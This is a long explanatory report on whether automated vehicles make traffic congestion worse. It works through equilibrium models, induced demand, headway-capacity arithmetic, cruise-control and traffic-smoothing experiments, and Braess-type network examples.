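# Do self-driving cars make traffic congestion worse? Models, experiments and evidence on how people and fleets respond

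## How traffic reaches an equilibrium and where automation enters

An automated vehicle drives itself, at least under some conditions, without a person supervising. With partial automation, a system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A robotaxi is a driverless automated vehicle that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet. Any of these can affect congestion, which is the extra time a trip takes compared with the same trip on an empty road. Part of the effect comes from how the cars drive, because a computer may keep a shorter or longer gap to the car ahead than a person would. The rest comes from how people use them. A commuter who can read or sleep on the way to work may accept a longer trip, leave at a busier hour or give up the train, and a car that needs no driver can travel empty.

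In March 2011 Sebastian Thrun, an engineer on Google's driverless car, told a TED audience that robotic precision could change highway capacity "by a factor of two or three" and "do away with all traffic jams on highways", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011). In November 2015 the transit consultant Jarrett Walker warned in Human Transit's *Self-Driving Cars* that the cars could add traffic. He described commuters who send the empty car home each morning, which doubles its trips, and shoppers whose cars circle the block until they have finished.

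Thrun was talking about the road and Walker about the people who use it, so both could be right. Whether traffic ends up faster or slower depends on how the two effects combine, which transport researchers work out using the idea of an equilibrium.

### Congestion as an equilibrium

Travel time on a road rises as more cars use it, and fewer drivers choose the road as travel time rises. Traffic reaches equilibrium when the number of drivers who want to use the road at its current speed equals the number it carries at that speed. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, illustrated this with a road that carries 600 vehicles an hour at 30 miles an hour. Traffic holds steady only if exactly 600 drivers an hour want to use the road at that speed. If 700 do, traffic builds up and the speed drops. If only 500 do, the speed rises.

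A forecast for a whole city must also have travel choices and delays that are consistent with each other. The choices must produce the delays, and the delays must lead travelers to make those choices. In an example from *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), an engineer repeatedly retimes the signals on two routes to suit the traffic each one carries, without accounting for how drivers will respond. Each new timing draws drivers from one route to the other, and after 20 rounds the delay on each route has risen from 2.1 minutes to 16.6.

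A user equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which no traveller can do better by changing their own choice. For route choice, it is named after the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop. His 1952 paper, *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for how traffic might spread over alternative routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Wardrop thought drivers would probably settle into this pattern. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. He called this pattern the most efficient, and researchers now call it the system optimum.

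A small example shows why the two differ. Suppose 1,500 drivers can choose between a long road that always takes 20 minutes and a short road that takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars. In user equilibrium, 1,000 of them take the short road, and it too takes 20 minutes. If only 500 took it, their trips would take 15 minutes and everyone else's would still take 20, so the average would fall to 18.3 minutes without making anyone's trip longer. But any driver on the long road could save almost five minutes by switching, so this pattern would not last without a toll or a controller. At the equilibrium, each further car on the short road adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of 1,000 others, a total delay of 10 minutes that its driver does not bear.

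Beckmann and McGuire left out road users "operating on a scale large enough to affect traffic conditions noticeably", such as large trucking firms and the armed forces. A big robotaxi fleet would also be in this group.

### How delay grows with traffic

To put numbers on an equilibrium, planners need a formula for travel time. The most popular dates from 1964 and comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

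t = t₀(1 + 0.15(x/C)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, x is the number of cars that want to use the road in an hour, and C is its capacity, the most vehicles per hour that can pass a point on it. Because of the fourth power, delay is negligible in light traffic but rises steeply as traffic grows. When x is half of C, the trip takes about 1 per cent longer than on an empty road. It takes 15 per cent longer when x equals C, 76 per cent longer at one and a half times C, and more than three times as long at twice C.

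This steepness is also why people hope automation will reduce congestion. If traffic volume x stays the same, doubling capacity C cuts the delay to a sixteenth. Tripling C, the upper end of Thrun's range, cuts it to an eighty-first, which is enough to eliminate the traffic jam.

Studies that represent automated driving as a larger C can go wrong by using the formula with the wrong definition of capacity. Boyles and colleagues point out that the values 0.15 and 4 belong with an obsolete "practical capacity", about 80 per cent of what engineers now call capacity. If C is the true capacity instead, those values give a delay of 15 per cent on a full road, when it should be 37 per cent. This mistake, which they call surprisingly common, understates both the benefit of extra capacity and the harm of extra traffic. Researchers also disagree about which values to use with true capacity. Among those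 that Boyles and colleagues list for freeways, one pair implies a delay of 20 per cent at capacity and another implies 83 per cent.

### What a trip costs the traveller

Wardrop assumed that drivers care only about travel time. He acknowledged that they also respond to "the comfort or discomfort of driving in general", but wrote that such psychological factors were hard to allow for. Automation changes how comfortable driving is, which his model leaves out.

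The usual fix is to replace journey time with generalised cost, which puts everything a traveller gives up for a trip, including money, time and comfort, on one scale. Beckmann and McGuire already counted money, time, accident risk and the nuisance of congestion. They argued that a driver who picks one route over another reveals a money value for each, whether or not the driver could state it. In its simplest form, generalised cost is the money spent plus the travel time in minutes multiplied by a money value per minute.

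The value of travel time is what a traveller would pay to shorten a trip by an hour. Small (2012) reviewed the research in *Valuation of Travel Time* and put it at about half the gross wage for the average commuter. At that rate, someone who earns $30 an hour would pay around $15 to save an hour, so the time spent on a 20-minute drive costs them about $5. If automation made that time 30 per cent less of a burden, the cost would fall to about $3.50.

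In the standard theory that Small sets out, the value of travel time equals (μ − u)/λ, where μ is what an extra hour in the day would add to a person's wellbeing, u is what the experience of an hour in the car adds (a negative number for those who hate driving), and λ is what an extra dollar adds. A self-driving car raises u but doesn't change μ, because an hour in even a very comfortable car is still an hour away from home or friends. So the value falls, but it reaches zero only if people enjoy the ride as much as they would enjoy a free hour.

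The size of this fall in the value of travel time was still an open question when Small wrote. He cited some evidence that the value had been drifting down for a given income, perhaps because cars had become more comfortable. He also cited a study in which commuters seemed not to mind the first 20 minutes of their trip, and automation has little unpleasantness to remove for people like that. But researchers generally assume that time in congestion is worse than time on an open road, so automation could bring the most relief where roads are already full.

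### One road, worked through

A single road is enough to show how these pieces interact. Let the travel time in minutes be

t = 10 + 10x/C

with C = 1,000 cars an hour. This is a straight-line version of the delay formula, which keeps the arithmetic short. Let the number of people who choose to drive be

x = 2000 − 50θt

where θ is how unpleasant a minute of travel is. Ordinary driving has θ = 1. The product θt is the perceived cost of the trip, in minutes of ordinary driving, and every extra minute of it puts off 50 drivers.

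At θ = 1, both equations hold when x = 1,000 and t = 20. If everyone gets an automated car that makes time on the road 30 per cent less unpleasant, and the road stays the same, θ falls to 0.7. A 20-minute trip then feels like 14 minutes, and 1,300 people want to make it. With 1,300 cars the trip takes 23 minutes, so only 1,195 people still want to drive. At that number the trip takes just under 22 minutes, and about 1,232 want to drive. The swings shrink each round, and traffic settles at about 1,222 cars and 22.2 minutes.

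The road is slower than before, but the perceived burden of a trip has dropped from 20 minutes to 15.6. If nobody had changed their plans, it would have dropped by 6 minutes. The added congestion offset 1.6 of those minutes, leaving travellers with a gain of 4.4.

At θ = 0.7 and a 20-minute trip, 1,300 people want to drive, so capacity must reach 1,300 to bring t back to 20. To avoid the slowdown, automated cars would have to enable the same road to carry 30 per cent more traffic.

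The 222 extra trips are induced travel, which is driving that appears because driving has become faster, cheaper or easier. Engineers have long known about it. Beckmann and McGuire blamed its neglect for "embarrassingly frequent" underestimates of the traffic on new roads. The best-known measurement is Duranton and Turner's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), which compared interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, which would make the roads look like the cause of growth that would have happened anyway. To address this, Duranton and Turner also predicted each city's highways from old maps of exploration routes between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network. They found that driving on interstates rises in proportion to lane kilometres. The extra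 traffic came from residents who drove more, from trucks and other commercial vehicles, and from people who moved to the city. Very little of it came from other roads.

Earlier studies, mostly of California or groups of US states, generally found a weaker response, with driving rising 3 to 7 per cent for every 10 per cent of extra road. Later studies have found responses closer to Duranton and Turner's. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports nearly the same result for Japan and for the 545 largest cities in Europe.

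By that standard, the drivers in the worked example respond weakly to added capacity. If capacity rises to 1,300 while θ stays at 1, only 83 more drivers appear and the trip shortens to 18.3 minutes. Under a one-for-one law, 300 more would appear and the trip would still take 20 minutes.

It is less clear that the law carries over to automation. The basic mechanism should, since faster roads attract drivers whether the speed comes from new lanes or from shorter gaps between cars. But part of the response that Duranton and Turner measured was migration towards cities with plenty of roads, and a technology that arrives in every city at once gives people no reason to move to one over another. Also, interstate lane kilometres in their average city grew by only about 6 per cent a decade, so applying their result to a doubling of capacity means extrapolating far beyond the typical change in their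 data.

### Miles, delay and welfare

People who say that automated cars will make traffic "worse" may mean more driving, slower trips, or a loss of welfare for travellers and everyone else. In the example, these measures don't always change in the same direction. The table gives the equilibrium for four combinations of θ and C. Total delay is the number of cars times the minutes each one loses compared with an empty road. Travellers' surplus, economists' usual measure of benefit, is the gap between the highest cost each person would have accepted and the cost they face, summed over everyone who drives.

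| | Trips per hour | Minutes per trip | Total delay (minutes) | Perceived cost per trip | Travellers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (θ = 1, C = 1,000) | 1,000 | 20.0 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 10,000 |
| Pleasanter time (θ = 0.7, C = 1,000) | 1,222 | 22.2 | 14,900 | 15.6 | 14,900 |
| More capacity (θ = 1, C = 1,300) | 1,083 | 18.3 | 9,000 | 18.3 | 11,700 |
| Both (θ = 0.7, C = 1,300) | 1,300 | 20.0 | 13,000 | 14.0 | 16,900 |

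(Total delay and surplus match in the first two rows only because of the round numbers in the example.)

Vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance driven by all vehicles with or without people in them, rises in every case. It rises in proportion to the number of trips because the length of the road is fixed. Delay rises in some cases and falls in others, and the result can depend on whether it is measured per trip or in total. In the last row, each driver is delayed by the same 10 minutes as at the start, but total delay is higher because there are 300 more drivers. Travellers benefit in all three cases, and they benefit more from the change that slows the road than from the one that speeds it up.

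This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. On a single road where everyone gets the improvement, pleasanter travel increases congestion but still leaves travellers better off. The perceived cost of a trip can't rise, because if it did, fewer people would drive and the road would be faster. With each minute also less unpleasant, the perceived cost would then have fallen.

The argument breaks down when only some people have the new cars. If half the potential drivers in the example get them, the trip takes 21.1 minutes. It feels like 14.7 to the people in automated cars. To the others it feels like the full 21.1, a minute more than before, and some of them give up the trip. Martin and Fairweather (2019), in *The Potential Distributional Impacts of Automated Vehicle Technologies*, worry about this stage. They argue that automation lowers the private cost of driving but does not change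 the cost that each car imposes on others. If that cost is measured in minutes, they are right, and if anything they understate the problem, since an extra car delays the others more when the road is fuller. If it is measured in discomfort, they are right only while most of the others still drive themselves. With everyone at θ = 0.7, an extra car delays the others by a total of 12.2 minutes, which feels like 8.6, less than the 10 at the start.

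The surplus column leaves out the price of the cars, exhaust and noise, crashes, and the effects on bus passengers in the same traffic. A full account of welfare would include them.

### Where automation enters

Automated driving can affect this equilibrium by changing six things: the following distance between cars, which routes people take, when they leave, how many trips they make and how long those trips are, how many people switch from other ways of travelling, and how far cars drive empty.

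Following distance sets the headway, the time gap between one vehicle and the next in the same lane, and the headway determines the capacity C. Automation can raise or lower C. A cautious system that leaves a longer gap than people do lowers it.

Travellers' choices of route and departure time determine where and when traffic builds up. Adding capacity to one road draws traffic from others, and in some networks a new road slows everyone down, a result known as Braess's paradox. Economists use the bottleneck model to study how morning travellers trade off time in the queue against arriving too early or too late. A traveller who minds queueing less may be more willing to join the queue when it is longest. The single-road example leaves out both choices because it has only one route and one hour.

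More trips, longer trips and trips that used to go by train all add to traffic, by amounts that vary from place to place. Martin and Fairweather assume that extra congestion comes only from people who leave public transport. Under that assumption, congestion changes little in Austin, where the likely buyers of self-driving cars already drive to work. Lower-income commuters lose most in Washington, San Francisco and Chicago, where many well-paid people now take transit and many poorly paid people drive. The assumption leaves out longer trips by people who already drive. Martin and Fairweather partly acknowledge this, noting that the result for Austin could change if wealthier households moved further out.

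Empty miles, the distance a vehicle drives with no passenger, are the channel with the least benefit on the road itself. An empty car takes up as much room as a full one, and its owner gains off the road, by saving a parking fee or not buying a second car. If one empty car accompanies every ten occupied ones in the example at θ = 0.7, the trip takes 23.1 minutes and the number of people travelling drops from 1,222 to 1,191. The effect on congestion also depends on the direction of the empty trip, since a car that goes home in the morning mostly travels against the rush.

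Automation need not affect road capacity and travel demand at the same time. Martin and Fairweather argue that most of the gain in capacity comes only once all cars on the road are automated, while people want to travel more as soon as the first automated car is sold. If they are right about the order, a city could have years of slower traffic even if its roads eventually become faster.

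## Track and motorway tests of how automated driving changes road capacity

Travellers' responses to automation may use up some or all of the road space it frees, so the size of that gain matters. It depends on the gap each car keeps in steady traffic, which sets how many cars a lane can carry, and on how each car reacts when the one ahead slows, which determines whether traffic stays steady.

### Headway and capacity

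Engineers measure headway as the time between the front of one car passing a point and the front of the next car passing it, so it includes the time the first car takes to pass. A lane's capacity, in vehicles per hour, is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds. A lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour at a headway of 1.8 seconds, a common assumption for human drivers, and 3,000 at 1.2 seconds.

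Doubling or tripling capacity, as Thrun suggested, would mean cutting headways to 0.9 or 0.6 seconds. At 67 miles an hour, a headway of 0.6 seconds leaves about 13 metres between bumpers. Some modellers have assumed gaps this short. *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) gave automated cars a headway of 0.5 to 1 second, or 3,600 to 7,200 vehicles an hour, because they react much faster than people.

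The automation in ordinary cars has been more cautious. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows when necessary to keep a set gap behind the car ahead, while the driver steers. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested it on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. In over 1,200 miles of driving, each car followed a lead car through a series of planned speed changes, and they fitted an equation to its response. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds, plus a fixed distance of 5 to 15 metres.

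With those values, a lane of five-metre cars in steady traffic at 56 miles an hour could carry about 2,350 to 3,000 vehicles an hour on the shortest gap setting and 1,300 to 1,700 on the longest. Each of the seven car models could therefore raise capacity above the standard figure for human drivers or reduce it below that figure, depending on which setting the driver picks.

### Mixing automated and human-driven cars

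For many years automated cars will share lanes with human drivers. Let m be the capacity of a road when people drive all the cars, M its capacity when all are automated, and a the automated share. The average headway is then a × 3,600/M + (1 − a) × 3,600/m seconds, and dividing 3,600 by it gives

C(a) = mM/(am + (1 − a)M)

If a lane carries m = 2,000 vehicles an hour with no automated cars and M = 3,000 with only automated cars, the average headways are 1.8 and 1.2 seconds. When half the cars are automated, the average headway is 1.5 seconds, so capacity is 2,400 vehicles an hour. This is below 2,500, the midpoint of the two capacities, because capacity is inversely proportional to the average headway. For the same reason, early adopters add less capacity than late ones. The first quarter of cars to switch adds 182 vehicles an hour, and the last quarter adds 333.

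The formula assumes that an automated car keeps its short gap behind any vehicle. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) compares this with the stricter assumption that it does so only behind another automated car. If the two kinds of car are mixed at random, the stricter assumption reduces the share of cars keeping the short gap from a to a². *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound, whatever order the cars come in.

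The table shows capacity under both assumptions. Its last column applies the simple formula to automated cars with a headway of 2.4 seconds, close to what the longest cruise control settings imply.

| Automated share | 1.2 s behind any car | 1.2 s only behind automated cars | 2.4 s behind any car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2,069 | 2,007 | 1,935 |
| 25% | 2,182 | 2,043 | 1,846 |
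| 50% | 2,400 | 2,182 | 1,714 |
| 75% | 2,667 | 2,462 | 1,600 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The stricter assumption suits connected cars, which exchange data by radio. A connected car can receive a signal that a car several places ahead is braking before its own sensors could detect the effect, so it can follow closely without much risk. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) models a system in which each car receives the position, speed and acceleration of several cars in front. A human-driven car in the line interrupts this flow of data, and the car behind it often has to drop back. Platoons are lines of connected cars driving close together. Jin, Čičić and colleagues (2020) see significant potential in them in *Analysis and Design of Vehicle Platooning Operations on Mixed-Traffic Highways*, but warn that interaction with other traffic may limit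 the gain in practice.

Martin and Fairweather's argument that most of the capacity gain comes late is therefore much stronger for connected cars. When half the cars are automated, capacity has risen by 40 per cent of the eventual gain under the simple formula, but by only 18 per cent under the stricter one. Gunter and colleagues noted in 2019 that cars on the market were not yet connected in this way.

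### How a small slowdown becomes a wave

Dividing 3,600 by the headway gives the flow of steady traffic, but dense traffic is often unsteady. When one driver eases off, the driver behind takes a moment to notice. By then the gap has shrunk, so the second driver has to brake a little harder, and the third harder still. Some way back, cars stop. They pull away as the road ahead clears, while new arrivals stop behind them, so the jam travels backwards along the road. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. If each car slows by only 5 per cent more than the one ahead, the slowdown is more than two and a half times as large after 20 cars.

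All seven cruise control systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were string unstable, on both their shortest and longest following settings. To check this on the road, they had seven cars of the same model follow a lead car in a line at 50 miles an hour, each on its shortest setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles an hour, the last car slowed by 25 and fell below its cruise control's minimum speed, so its driver had to take over. On average, each car's slowdown was about 23 per cent larger than that of the car in front.

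In simulations of the same model at its longest gap setting, the slowdown grew much more slowly, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. So the short gaps that let a lane carry more cars also tend to make its traffic less stable.

Human drivers also cause waves, and the researchers did not compare them with cruise control, so these tests don't establish that cruise control makes waves worse than they are now. The researchers cautioned that the systems might still do better than people. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) also found string instability in an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car, although some disturbances shrank in lines of moderate length (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*).

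### One controlled car on a ring

Unlike those cruise controls, a car designed to smooth traffic can dissipate stop-and-go waves. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round. They followed Japanese experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which waves had formed without a junction, lane change or obstacle. Stern's team told drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every run, and the researchers then changed how a single car drove.

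In the first run, a computer held that car at a chosen speed unless it came too close to the car ahead. The car stopped repeatedly speeding up and braking, and the drivers behind it drove more steadily. At the best setting, 7.5 metres a second (17 miles an hour), variation in speed fell by 81 per cent and fuel use by 43 per cent compared with when the wave was present. Throughput, the number of cars passing a point per hour, rose by 14 per cent, from 1,827 to 2,085. When the researchers raised the chosen speed to 8 metres a second, faster than the traffic could average, the wave returned.

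In the second run, a trained person drove the car in the same way without automation, and throughput rose by 10 per cent. In the third, the computer calculated a target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. Traffic speed varied 55 per cent less, but throughput fell by 2.5 per cent.

There is strong evidence that one car can calm a wave on a ring, but weaker evidence that this lets the road carry more traffic. The 14 per cent figure comes from a single 55-second stretch of one run. When the researchers repeated the same speed setting later in that run, throughput was only 6 per cent above its level during the wave. After they handed the car back to its human driver, throughput averaged 2,133 vehicles an hour, higher than at any point under the controller, even though the wave came back. The number of cars on the ring was also fixed, so throughput could change only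 through average speed, whereas on a motorway cars join, leave and change lanes.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Several of the same researchers later tested the idea in real traffic as part of CIRCLES, a consortium that included engineers from General Motors, Nissan and Toyota. In November 2022 they sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central computer combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data, which was delayed by about three minutes, and sent each car a target speed. In 97 of the cars, an onboard computer then changed the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, much as a driver would with the buttons on the steering wheel. The available gaps were about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, so the experiment did not rely on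 unusually close following.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest published result, from a test of one car. The researchers controlled the acceleration of a Toyota directly and used roadside cameras to track the cars around it for an hour on 16 November. The variance of speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car was half that in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

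That distance gives a rough idea of how many such cars a motorway would need. If heavy traffic has 40 cars on each kilometre of lane, 600 metres holds 24 of them, so smoothing a whole lane would take about 4 per cent of cars. The researchers expected theirs to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. The comparison also covers only one car on one morning, and the traffic in front of it and behind it may have differed for other reasons.

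Hayat and colleagues measured steadiness, not how many cars the road could carry. Other work on the test has focused on fuel. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of an article by the Berkeley team, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths, derived from nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same cameras, to study how smoother traffic could affect emissions. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician at Temple University and one of the project's leaders, expected lower fuel use and a more pleasant ride, but said in Temple's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that "these vehicles will not eliminate congestion".

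### Recordings of automated cars in traffic

The cars in Nashville ran software written to improve traffic, whereas carmakers and robotaxi companies design theirs mainly for safety and comfort. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, studied automated cars that weren't programmed to improve traffic. They fitted a standard car-following model to each of more than 10 million four-second recordings of one car following another. The recordings came from public datasets, including those of the robotaxi company Waymo and the ride-hailing company Lyft. They then used the results to simulate traffic with different shares of automated cars.

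The effect of automated cars on flow reversed with speed. At 22 miles an hour (10 metres a second), they kept longer headways than human drivers, so adding more of them reduced the flow. At 45 and 67 miles an hour, they kept shorter headways and the flow rose. In the mixed-traffic formula, M was below m in slow traffic and above it in fast traffic, so no single value of M describes these cars.

Shorter headways at speed let a road carry more cars before a queue forms, but once there is a queue, the flow depends on how closely cars follow each other at low speed. In the simulations, all-automated traffic had the lowest flow of the mixtures shown once the road was congested.

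Waves were also worst at low speed. In simulated lines of 100 cars at 22 miles an hour, with many automated cars bunched together, a slowdown grew to at least about 3.5 times its original size in the worst 5 per cent of runs. At 45 miles an hour the figure was 1.4, and at 67 there was hardly any growth. Bunching raises capacity at higher speeds, but it also puts cars that share a tendency to amplify slowdowns one behind another. A lane reserved for automated cars could have both effects.

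Lyu and colleagues argue that longer gaps, the remedy suggested by the cruise control simulations, would reduce capacity without necessarily stopping the waves. They would rather change how the car responds to speed changes by the car ahead, which need not affect the gap it keeps in steady traffic. They also found that the disturbances that grow are slow, with a cycle of about a minute or longer, so a short test could miss them.

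The reversal with speed may be partly due to where the cars were driving. Lyu and colleagues point out that many of the high-speed recordings of automated cars come from motorways, where everyone drives differently than on other roads. The datasets they name date from 2020 and 2021, so the newest robotaxis may follow other cars more closely or less closely than the recorded cars did.

Other recent work on these datasets has similar problems. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) found that headways in the Waymo and Lyft data were longer on average than in two sets of motorway data, and more varied than in any of the other datasets it examined. It attributes the variety to the mix of automated and human drivers, but stop-and-start city traffic could also explain it. On city streets, capacity depends heavily on how quickly a line of cars gets moving when the light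 turns green. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) warns that Waymo's smoothing of its published data may obscure how cars move at that moment.

Travel times depend heavily on which of these headways automated cars end up keeping. On the single road worked through earlier, a 30 per cent fall in the unpleasantness of travel lengthened the trip from 20 minutes to 22.2 when capacity stayed the same. If every car is automated and capacity rises by half, as it would with headways of 1.2 seconds instead of 1.8, the trip takes 18.9 minutes, not counting any drivers who switch from other routes. With headways of 2.4 seconds, capacity falls by a quarter and the trip takes 25 minutes. With cars like those in Lyu and colleagues' simulations, queues could form later in the rush hour but take longer to clear.

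## Route choice when automated cars raise capacity on some roads more than others

A road that gains capacity draws drivers from other roads, and on their way to it they may crowd roads that gained none. Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in a 2018 conference paper whether this could make traffic worse overall. They concluded that it could in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019), and reached the same main results in a journal version printed in 2020.

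Mehr and Horowitz model only route choice. The number of cars travelling between each pair of places is fixed, so automation brings no new trips. Every car, automated or not, takes the quickest route, which leads to Wardrop's user equilibrium. Automated cars differ from the others only in needing less road space, because they keep a shorter gap behind whatever vehicle is ahead. Mehr and Horowitz add up everyone's travel time and call the sum "total delay", although it includes the time that trips would take on empty roads.

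### When automation cannot slow traffic

Mehr and Horowitz prove that total travel time cannot rise if all the cars share one origin and one destination and automation raises capacity by the same proportion on every road.

The ratio of a road's all-human capacity m to its all-automated capacity M is the space an automated car needs compared with a human-driven one. If capacity rises from 2,000 to 3,000 vehicles an hour, the ratio is two-thirds, and three automated cars take up as much room as two others. With h human-driven cars and v automated ones, travel time on the road is

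t = t₀ + γ(h/m + v/M)^β

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, and γ and β set how steeply delay grows. Write μ for the ratio m/M. The expression in brackets then equals (h + μv)/m, so the road is exactly as slow as if it carried h + μv human-driven cars and no automated ones.

The proof uses this to build an auxiliary network, an imaginary copy of the real one in which people drive every car. Each automated car becomes a fraction μ of a human-driven car on the same route. Every road, and therefore every route, then takes as long in the copy as in the real network. If no driver in the real network can save time by switching routes, no driver in the copy can either, so an equilibrium in one is an equilibrium in the other.

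The copy has only one kind of car. Researchers already knew that in such networks, travel time between two places never falls when more cars make the trip. If r cars travel in the real network and a share α of them is automated, the copy carries r(1 − α) + μαr cars. This number shrinks as α grows, so travel time in the copy stays the same or falls. Each trip in the real network takes the same time as in the copy, and the total for all cars is r times that, so the total also stays the same or falls.

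The method also works for a city with many origins and destinations, as long as the automated share is the same for every kind of trip. It relies on a standard property of networks with one kind of car. When demand changes, and each group of travellers' change in number of cars is multiplied by its change in travel time, the sum over all groups is never negative. So if every group's demand in the copy shrinks by the same percentage, total travel time in the real network cannot rise, though some travellers may still have a slower trip. If automation spreads unevenly, the property no longer rules out a rise in total travel time.

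### Three towns

Mehr and Horowitz use a network that Caroline Fisk introduced in 1979 to show what uneven adoption can do. Three one-way roads join its three towns, A, B and C. In the version below, travel times are in minutes and traffic can be split into fractions of a car.

The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per car on that road. The direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes plus one minute per car. Seventeen drivers go from A to B and 90 go from B to C, with no choice of route. Another 20 go from A to C, either directly or through B.

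Let x be the number of A–C drivers who go through B. With no automation, the route through B takes (17 + x) + (90 + x) minutes, and the direct road takes 90 + (20 − x). These times are equal when x = 1, so 19 drivers go directly and one goes through B, and all 20 take 109 minutes. The A–B drivers take 18 minutes and the B–C drivers 91. The total travel time is 17 × 18 + 90 × 91 + 20 × 109 = 10,676 minutes.

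Now suppose all 17 A–B drivers get automated cars that need a quarter of the space. Together they take up the space of 4.25 ordinary cars, so the trip through B takes (4.25 + x) + (90 + x) minutes. This equals the time on the direct road when x = 5.25. The A–B trip falls to 9.5 minutes, but the B–C trip rises to 95.25 because 4.25 more cars now use that road. Total travel time rises by 1.4 per cent to 10,829 minutes.

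If nobody had changed route, the total would have fallen to 10,446.5. The A–C drivers who switch save time for themselves, but each adds a minute to the trips of 90 other people.

In the last two columns of the table, the space saving is the same on all three roads and the automated cars are spread evenly over the three groups.

| | No automation | All A–B cars automated | Half of each group automated | All cars automated |
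|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B trip (17 drivers) | 18.0 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 9.3 |
| B–C trip (90 drivers) | 91.0 | 95.3 | 68.1 | 27.5 |
| A–C trip (20 drivers) | 109.0 | 104.8 | 90.6 | 36.8 |
| Total minutes | 10,676 | 10,829 | 8,326 | 3,367 |

When adoption is spread evenly among drivers, the total falls, as expected from the auxiliary network, although the A–B drivers have a slower trip at the halfway stage than at the start. Full automation cuts the total by more than two-thirds. The extra congestion in this network therefore comes from the order in which people get the cars.

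Mehr and Horowitz suggest that A–B could be the commute from a high-income neighbourhood, where people buy automated cars first. They conclude that travellers on the other trips would lose. In their example, however, only the B–C drivers lose, while the A–C drivers save more than four minutes each. Mehr's dissertation, *Smart Traffic Operation* (Zahedi Mehr, 2019), describes the mechanism more exactly: the quicker A–B road attracts cars bound for C, and these slow the busy road beyond B.

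### A shortcut that slows everyone

Unequal capacity gains can raise total travel time even when everyone has the same origin and destination. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new road makes every trip longer, although each driver who uses it is trying to save time. Mehr and Horowitz give an example in which automation has this effect by adding capacity to an existing road.

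Six units of traffic travel from A to D, where a unit could be a thousand cars. One route passes through B and another through C. The roads A–B and C–D are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes for every unit of traffic on it. The roads B–D and A–C are wide but long, and each takes 50 minutes plus one minute for every unit of traffic on it. A cross road from B to C takes 10 minutes plus its traffic divided by its capacity K, and creates a third route, A–B–C–D, which avoids both long roads but uses both narrow ones.

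If z units use the cross road and the rest divide evenly between the other two routes, each of those routes takes 83 + 4.5z minutes. The route over the cross road takes 70 + 10z + z/K. They are equal when

z = 13/(5.5 + 1/K)

A larger K therefore means a larger z, which makes everyone's trip longer, since each trip takes 83 + 4.5z minutes. A car that moves to the cross road leaves a long road with spare capacity and joins a second narrow road, where it delays others much more.

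| Capacity of the cross road | Traffic on it | Minutes per trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 83.0 | 498.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 84.1 | 504.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 90.8 | 544.8 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 92.0 | 552.0 |

Mehr and Horowitz assume that automation raises capacity only on the cross road, from 0.5 to 1. Going from no automation to full automation then increases the total from 544.8 to 552, or 1.3 per cent. If capacity doubled on all five roads instead, the total would fall to 456.

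These totals are recalculated from the capacities in the 2019 preprint, because the totals printed there do not match them. The preprint and Zahedi Mehr's dissertation both give 504.3 with no automation and 518.6 with a tenth of the cars automated. Those figures result from a capacity of 0.02 for human-driven cars on the cross road, but both works print 0.5. The printed capacity is probably the intended one, because the dissertation also graphs a variant in which human-driven cars have the same capacities. Its total with no automation must therefore be the same, and the graph's scale runs only from 542 to 552, which excludes 504.3. The direction of the effect is the same with either value, but with 0.02 the rise from no automation to full automation is larger, at 9.5 per cent.

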